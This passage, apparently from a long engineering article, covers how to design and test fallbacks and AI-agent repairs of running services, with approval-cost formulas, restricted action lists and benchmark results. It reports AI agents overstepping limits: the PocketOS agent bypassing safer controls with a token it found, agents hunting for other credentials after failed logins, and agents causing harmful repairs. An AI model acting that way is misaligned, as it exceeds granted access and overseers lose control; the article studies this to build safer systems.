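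The test shows how much work blocking leaves unfinished, but not how much harm it prevents, because the reward measures only success at the task. It also doesn't show whether searching for an undo works better than blocking more calls. The tasks were ordinary requests, so blocking could leave more or less work unfinished during repairs.

Asking the user instead of refusing should recover some of the lost work. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but they report no comparative results for it. Their version approves a call if it finds a word of consent in the user's recent messages, so a "yes" to another question could let a deletion through. Each approval should apply only to one specific call.

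### Typed repair actions

Another approach is to give the agent a short list of permitted repairs instead of judging every command it might try. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) does this for online services made up of many small programs. The agent can propose only seven actions: restart a service, direct traffic away from it, direct traffic back, cut off an unstable service, limit the rate of requests, change the capacity, or return to an earlier configuration. Each action's type determines how the system recovers if the action fails, for example by repeating it or applying its opposite.

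A repair proceeds as follows:

1. An ordinary program, without AI, uses records of recent traffic to work out which services the repair may affect and in what order to restart them.
2. The agent proposes a plan made up of the seven actions.
3. A small trusted program checks the agent's permissions, the range of services, conflicts with other repairs and limits on how often actions may run. If it rejects the plan, it gives the reason, and the agent can try up to three times.
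4. A second agent reviews the plan.
5. The trusted program carries out the plan, logs each step, and undoes or compensates for completed steps if a later one fails.

Irreversible actions are not on the agent's list of permitted actions, and an operator has to authorize them separately. Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if response times or error rates became more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

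| What the agent could use | Harmful repairs in simulation | Harmful repairs in a running test system |
|---|---|---|
| Any command | 77% | 90% of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| The seven actions, with a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 |

These differences are large, but even with no harm in 50 repairs, the true rate of harm could be as high as 7%. The agents used GPT-4, so a current model might do less harm with unrestricted commands.

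A repair that is easy to undo can still do damage, as the 24% in simulation shows. In traffic records from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and as many as 177. The system therefore directs traffic away from any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it. It can do this only if the records are good. Records covering half of the requests revealed only 46% of the connections between services.

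The restrictions also slow recovery. Some services restart automatically in about 10 seconds, but took about 23 when the agent had to diagnose the fault and plan the repair first. The tests don't show how many faults the seven actions would leave unrepaired, because the actions suited all five types of fault that Bindschaedler introduced. The actions would not fix corrupted data, for example. An organization can add actions if it defines how to reverse or compensate for them, and any other repair has to go to a person.

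Limiting an agent to a short list of actions works only if its computer holds no credentials that give direct access to the same systems. Abdelwahab notes that Railway had safer ways to manage a database, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them with a token it had found. It also helps to have the agent stop when a login fails, because both at PocketOS and in the case of the exposed secrets, the agent responded to an access problem by looking for other credentials.

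### When waiting for approval is more dangerous

Asking a person takes time, and the fault may do more damage while the agent waits. Let e be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, s the share of wrong actions that the reviewer would catch, and H the extra loss from a wrong action. Let C be the average loss per hour of waiting, and t the number of hours until someone answers. Asking is worthwhile if

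e × s × H > C × t.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a damaged database and start again. There is a 2% chance that deletion is a mistake, a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, and a wrong deletion causes a loss of 100,000 units. Asking the reviewer first therefore prevents an expected loss of 1,600 units. If the outage causes a loss of 500 units an hour, the agent should ask if someone will answer within about three hours. At night, an answer might take eight hours, and the outage would cause a loss of 4,000 units in that time.

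By this formula, the agent should delete the database at night without asking for approval. But it could instead start a new database next to the old one, which would restore the service at once and leave the deletion until morning. If approval takes too long, a designer should look for an option like this before letting the agent skip approval.

Sometimes the urgent step is irreversible. On October 20, 2026, an attacker broke into Railway's systems. The first exploit was at 07:28 UTC, and engineers discovered the intruder at 13:58 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attacker obtained and decrypted stored settings, which often include passwords and keys, from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. Datta describes how Railway asked AI companies to revoke its customers' keys, paused new deployments and invalidated older access tokens.

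Revoking a key is permanent, but its owner can get a new one. Until someone revokes a leaked key, a thief can use it. Suppose that a needless revocation does 200 units of harm, 30% of suspected leaks are false alarms, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. Asking a reviewer before revoking then prevents an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 = 48 units of harm. If waiting adds an average of 1,000 units of harm an hour, the agent should ask only if someone will answer within about three minutes.

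The owner can approve some emergency actions in advance. The approval should specify the exact action, the evidence the agent needs before taking it, and how often the agent may take it. For example, an agent might be allowed to revoke any key it finds on a public website, up to five an hour, if it alerts a person each time. Without the limit, a faulty detector or an attacker who has learned the rule could cause the agent to revoke every key the company has.

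The designer must also decide what the agent does when nobody answers. Usually it should keep the fault contained and not take the irreversible step. In the basement, though, waiting makes the harm irreversible. An agent may stop the pump without asking, because someone can restart it at any time in the next six hours. If nobody has replied after five hours and no one is on the way, the agent should restart the pump unless the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 91%, the threshold calculated earlier for when no one is coming.

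## Testing a fallback before relying on it

Engineers often test a fallback by starting with a healthy system, causing one fault, and ending the test when the alarm clears. The basement pump would pass such a test because the alarm would sound, the pump would stop with its bearing undamaged, and the test would end hours before the water reached the generator.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes a fallback that Amazon's online shop used in about 2001. Each web server had a cache, a local store of recent answers, for shipping speeds. If the cache failed, the server asked the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and the direct requests locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did every Amazon fulfillment center, because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only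 have been unable to see shipping speeds. Simulating one failed cache would not have exposed the problem, because it occurred only when caches failed on many machines at once.

### Starting from a damaged system

A fallback runs when something is already wrong, so its test should start with something wrong too, such as a low battery, a nearly full disk or an outdated backup. The tester can find more starting states by going through the list of the fallback's assumptions and making each one false in turn.

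A test of a fallback needs to reproduce the conditions the fallback will run in, as well as the event that triggers it. AWS gives the example of a program with a fallback for when a request for more memory fails. A tester can simulate that failure on a computer with plenty of memory, but a real failure usually means that memory has almost run out, so the fallback has to work with very little.

AI agents do much worse when they start from a damaged state. In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), five models took over command-line tasks that a weaker model had failed, starting from what it had left behind. They completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% in the standard test with a clean start. Part of the drop may be because tasks that a weak model fails are probably harder than average. But the ranking also changed, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first to third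 and GPT-5 taking first place. A good score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with repairs.

### Adding a second fault

The tester should also cause a second fault while the fallback is still running. A system with 12 responses has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of different responses, or 132 if the order matters, as it often does. There are 12 more cases because each response can run again, as Lunar Trailblazer's over-voltage protection did.

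With five starting states and a second fault that can arrive early, midway or late, the 144 cases become 2,160 tests. At ten minutes each, they would take 15 days without a break. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a resource, or in which one response changes something the other measures. For software, an article in ACM Queue describes simulations in which the test program controls the order of events and can try every possible order.

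A test's result can also depend on earlier recoveries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of a fault changed across successive failures. A test report should therefore record when each fault occurred and what state the previous recovery had left the system in.

### Running on after the alarm clears

A test should continue until normal operation has resumed and the system has done whatever people will next need from it. In *Resilient Virtualized Systems Using ReHype* (2021), the researchers injected faults into the software that runs virtual machines. About 50 seconds later, they destroyed and recreated one virtual machine to check that the recovered software could still do this. The pump test ends when the pump is back in service, the basement is dry and the generator has started.

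The final check must test for damage separately from success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved 129 states in which an AI agent had just made a real mistake, and had up to 12 models continue from each. In one set of simulated apps, 84 runs completed the task, but 40 of them left the original mistake uncorrected, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. In another set, 84 runs corrected the mistake after receiving a repair plan, but 13 of them later undid the correction.

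Before testing any model, the researchers also checked which mistakes could be repaired. They found a working repair for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. Without this step, a tester cannot tell whether a model failed because it recovered poorly or because no recovery was possible.

### Comparing with a run without the fallback

Even a long test doesn't show which harm came from the fallback and which from the original fault. To separate them, the tester saves the state just before the fallback starts, then runs one copy with the fallback and one without. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, call it a rescue if only the run with the recovery action succeeds, and harm if only the run without it succeeds. Then

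average effect = rescue rate − harm rate.

A fallback that raises the success rate by 3 percentage points could have rescued 3 cases in 100 and harmed none, or rescued 23 and harmed 20. A designer would probably approve the first but not the second, so a report should give both the rescue rate and the harm rate.

Xiao and colleagues trained a program on such pairs to recognize when an agent doing simulated household tasks should look at its surroundings again. The program raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine successes in 300 runs, and never interrupted an agent whose information was correct.

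When harm can be severe, recording only success or failure is too coarse, so the tester should also compare the losses. Measuring excess harm requires a copy of the test situation for every available course of action, including doing nothing. Some sets of copies should contain a false alarm and no fault, and these runs have to continue past the first mistake. In one test by Mao and colleagues, a false complaint about a double booking can lead an agent to delete a valid reminder and then publish a false cancellation.

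The comparison can go wrong in several ways:

- The copies may start too late. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that measuring an event's total effect requires splitting the runs before the event. If the pump is already off in both copies, both basements flood and the fallback appears to do no harm.
- An AI agent may act differently in two runs from the same state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore also replays the agent's original action and lets the agent continue afresh, which shows how much the outcome varies by chance.
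- Physical machines never start in exactly the same state twice. *FactoryBench* (2026) records one run without a fault and several with it, and keeps the faulty run whose earlier sensor readings match most closely.

Companies can also make comparisons on live services. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) describes a test at Netflix in which calls to one service fail for 0.15% of requests, while another 0.15% serve as a control group. The control group has no fault, so the test measures the combined effect of the fault and the fallback. Separating their effects would require a third group with the fault but no fallback. A test this small also cannot reveal an overload. For example, Amazon's database could probably have handled direct requests from 0.15% of customers.

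### What 300 harmless trials prove

If a fallback does harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials still allow at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without harm | Harm rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
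| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, suggest that an AI agent configuring a telecom network should damage existing services no more than about once in 100,000 runs. Showing this by trials alone would take about 300,000 runs. In their pilot, they found no damage in 4 to 20 runs for each way of controlling the network. They attribute this largely to the network's strict separation of customers, so the pilot is weak evidence of how careful the agents would be on a network without it.

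The trials also have to be independent. If a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each and every repeat gives the same result, it has 30 trials, not 300, and the harm rate could be almost 10%.

Whether a 1% chance of losing the equipment is acceptable depends on what the equipment is worth. For a generator worth 200 units, the loss averages 2 units per alarm. For a spacecraft worth $500 million, it averages $5 million each time the fallback runs, and no project can afford enough trials to rule out much smaller rates.

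Deliberately causing a known problem, as suggested earlier for simulations, also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose records show that the power fails during at most one fallback in 1,000. If the team forces a power failure in 300 trials and sees no harm, the harm rate given a power failure is at most about 1%, so power failures cause harm in at most about one fallback in 100,000. The calculation does not cover other causes, which engineers have to look for in the list of the fallback's assumptions and effects. They then have to test each cause or show that it cannot lead to harm.

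### Errors in the simulator

Most of these trials will be simulations, and the confidence calculation ignores the simulator's own errors:

real harm rate ≤ harm rate in the simulator + share of cases that are harmful in reality but harmless in the simulator.

More simulated runs give a more certain estimate of the harm rate in simulation, but not of how often the simulator misses harm that would occur on the real system. To put a limit on that, the team has to repeat some cases on the real system. If 60 randomly chosen cases are harmless on both, the real harm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The 60 real runs alone would support that limit, and adding simulated runs would not lower it. Simulators are therefore better at finding failures than at proving that there are none.

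A few real tests can still be very valuable, because a single run can reveal an error that occurs every time, such as pointing Lunar Trailblazer's solar arrays in the wrong direction.

### Live tests of AI agents that repair services

Two benchmarks from 2026 have AI agents repair running computer services, so the agents' changes affect simulated customers. The first, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent one problem at a time, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair. Some runs add brief, unrelated disturbances.

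In the second, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces about 60 faults in an hour, followed by another half hour of observation. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes, and about six are active at once. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and has to work out from the alerts what is wrong.

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Four combinations of agent and model, on 90 problems | Ten methods, nine of them with two models each, on three services |
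| Repaired | 40.4% to 78.5% of problems | 0% to 2.4% of faults |
| Actions that hit no live fault | Not reported | 46% and 47% for two of the methods |
| Damage done by the repair | No separate count | Failed and slow requests, compared with a run without an agent |

The repair rates differ so much partly because of the workload. One simple agent repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time to repair it. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models, and neither benchmark included the strongest models now available.

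SREGym's final check tests whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. For failures that can sustain themselves, it continues monitoring for a relapse. But an agent can pass even if it caused an outage along the way or damaged something the check doesn't cover. Agents repaired 22% to 62% of the problems they had diagnosed incorrectly. Some corrected themselves as they went, but others applied a familiar remedy without knowing the cause, which is risky in a system where that remedy could do harm.

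In SRE-Marathon, the two methods with the 46% and 47% shares took 69 and 68 actions. The count matches actions to faults by service, but a few faults cleared after an action on a neighboring service, so some of these actions may have helped. Acting on the right service didn't guarantee a repair either. For the simple agent, 44 of 46 actions targeted faults it never repaired.

SRE-Marathon measures damage by dividing the number of failed or slow requests in a run with the agent by the number in a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100% means customers were worse off with the agent. This happened for 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, and the worst reached 150.5%.

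Chance accounts for some of these differences. One method never changed anything, yet its results were 92.8% and 98.6%, so results can differ by several points without any repair. The benchmark compares each run with a single recording made without an agent, and repeating that recording would show how much the results vary. The measure would also miss the loss of any data that no customer requested during the run.

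The headline score does not count this damage. It deducts points only for attempting forbidden operations, and no agent attempted any. The combination with the 150.5% result therefore scored 23.5 out of 100, while the one that left customers best off, with a result of 77.4%, scored 21.0. Anyone choosing an agent for repairs should look at the degradation figures before the ranking.

### Reviewing the pump fallback

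Suppose the owner of the basement asks an approver to accept the original fallback, which stops the pump whenever the bearing alarm sounds. The approver might ask these questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How often is the alarm real? | A log of past alarms and what the mechanic found |
| How often does nobody come in time? | Call records that include nights, holidays and storms |
| How long does the basement stay safe? | Measurements of the rising water with the pump off, in dry and wet weather |
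| What if the basement is already partly flooded? | The same measurement from a higher starting level |
| What if the power or the phone network fails after the pump stops? | A test of each failure during the stop |
| What happens next if nobody acts? | A test that runs on until the water nears the generator |
| Is stopping better than the alternatives? | The expected loss for each course, using the answers above |

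If half of the alarms are real and nobody comes in time after 30% of them, stopping the pump does more harm than leaving it running, so the approver should reject the fallback.

The fallback would be acceptable with the float switch suggested earlier, which restarts the pump before the water reaches the generator. The switch has to override the bearing alarm, which may still be sounding and would otherwise stop the pump again. The pump should then keep running until a person resets it.

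With this switch, the generator floods only if the fault is real and nobody comes. If p is again the chance that the alarm is real and q the chance that nobody comes in time, the expected loss is 220pq. Letting the pump run from the start has an expected loss of 20p + 200pq, which is higher by 20p(1 − q). The changed fallback is therefore never worse than letting the pump run, even if most alarms are false rather than half, as the table assumes.

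| Chance that nobody comes | Stop | Keep running | Stop, with float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 33 |
| 70%, after lightning sets off 40 alarms | 140 | 80 | 77 |

These figures assume that the float switch always works. With q at 30%, the changed fallback is still better than continuing to run if the switch fails less than 26% of the time, and ten consecutive successful trials are just enough to show that at 95% confidence. If only 9% of alarms are real, the switch may fail no more than about 2.3% of the time, which would take about 130 consecutive successful trials to show. Adding a different kind of sensor to filter out false alarms may be cheaper.

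The approver should record the remaining risk, which is that a real fault occurs and nobody comes, and require a new review if anyone replaces the pump or moves the generator. The switch also needs regular tests, because it might otherwise sit unused for years. AWS avoids fallbacks where it can and, for this reason, runs the ones it needs as often as possible. Lifting the float by hand tests the switch and the wiring, but not whether the float rises freely, so some tests should use water.
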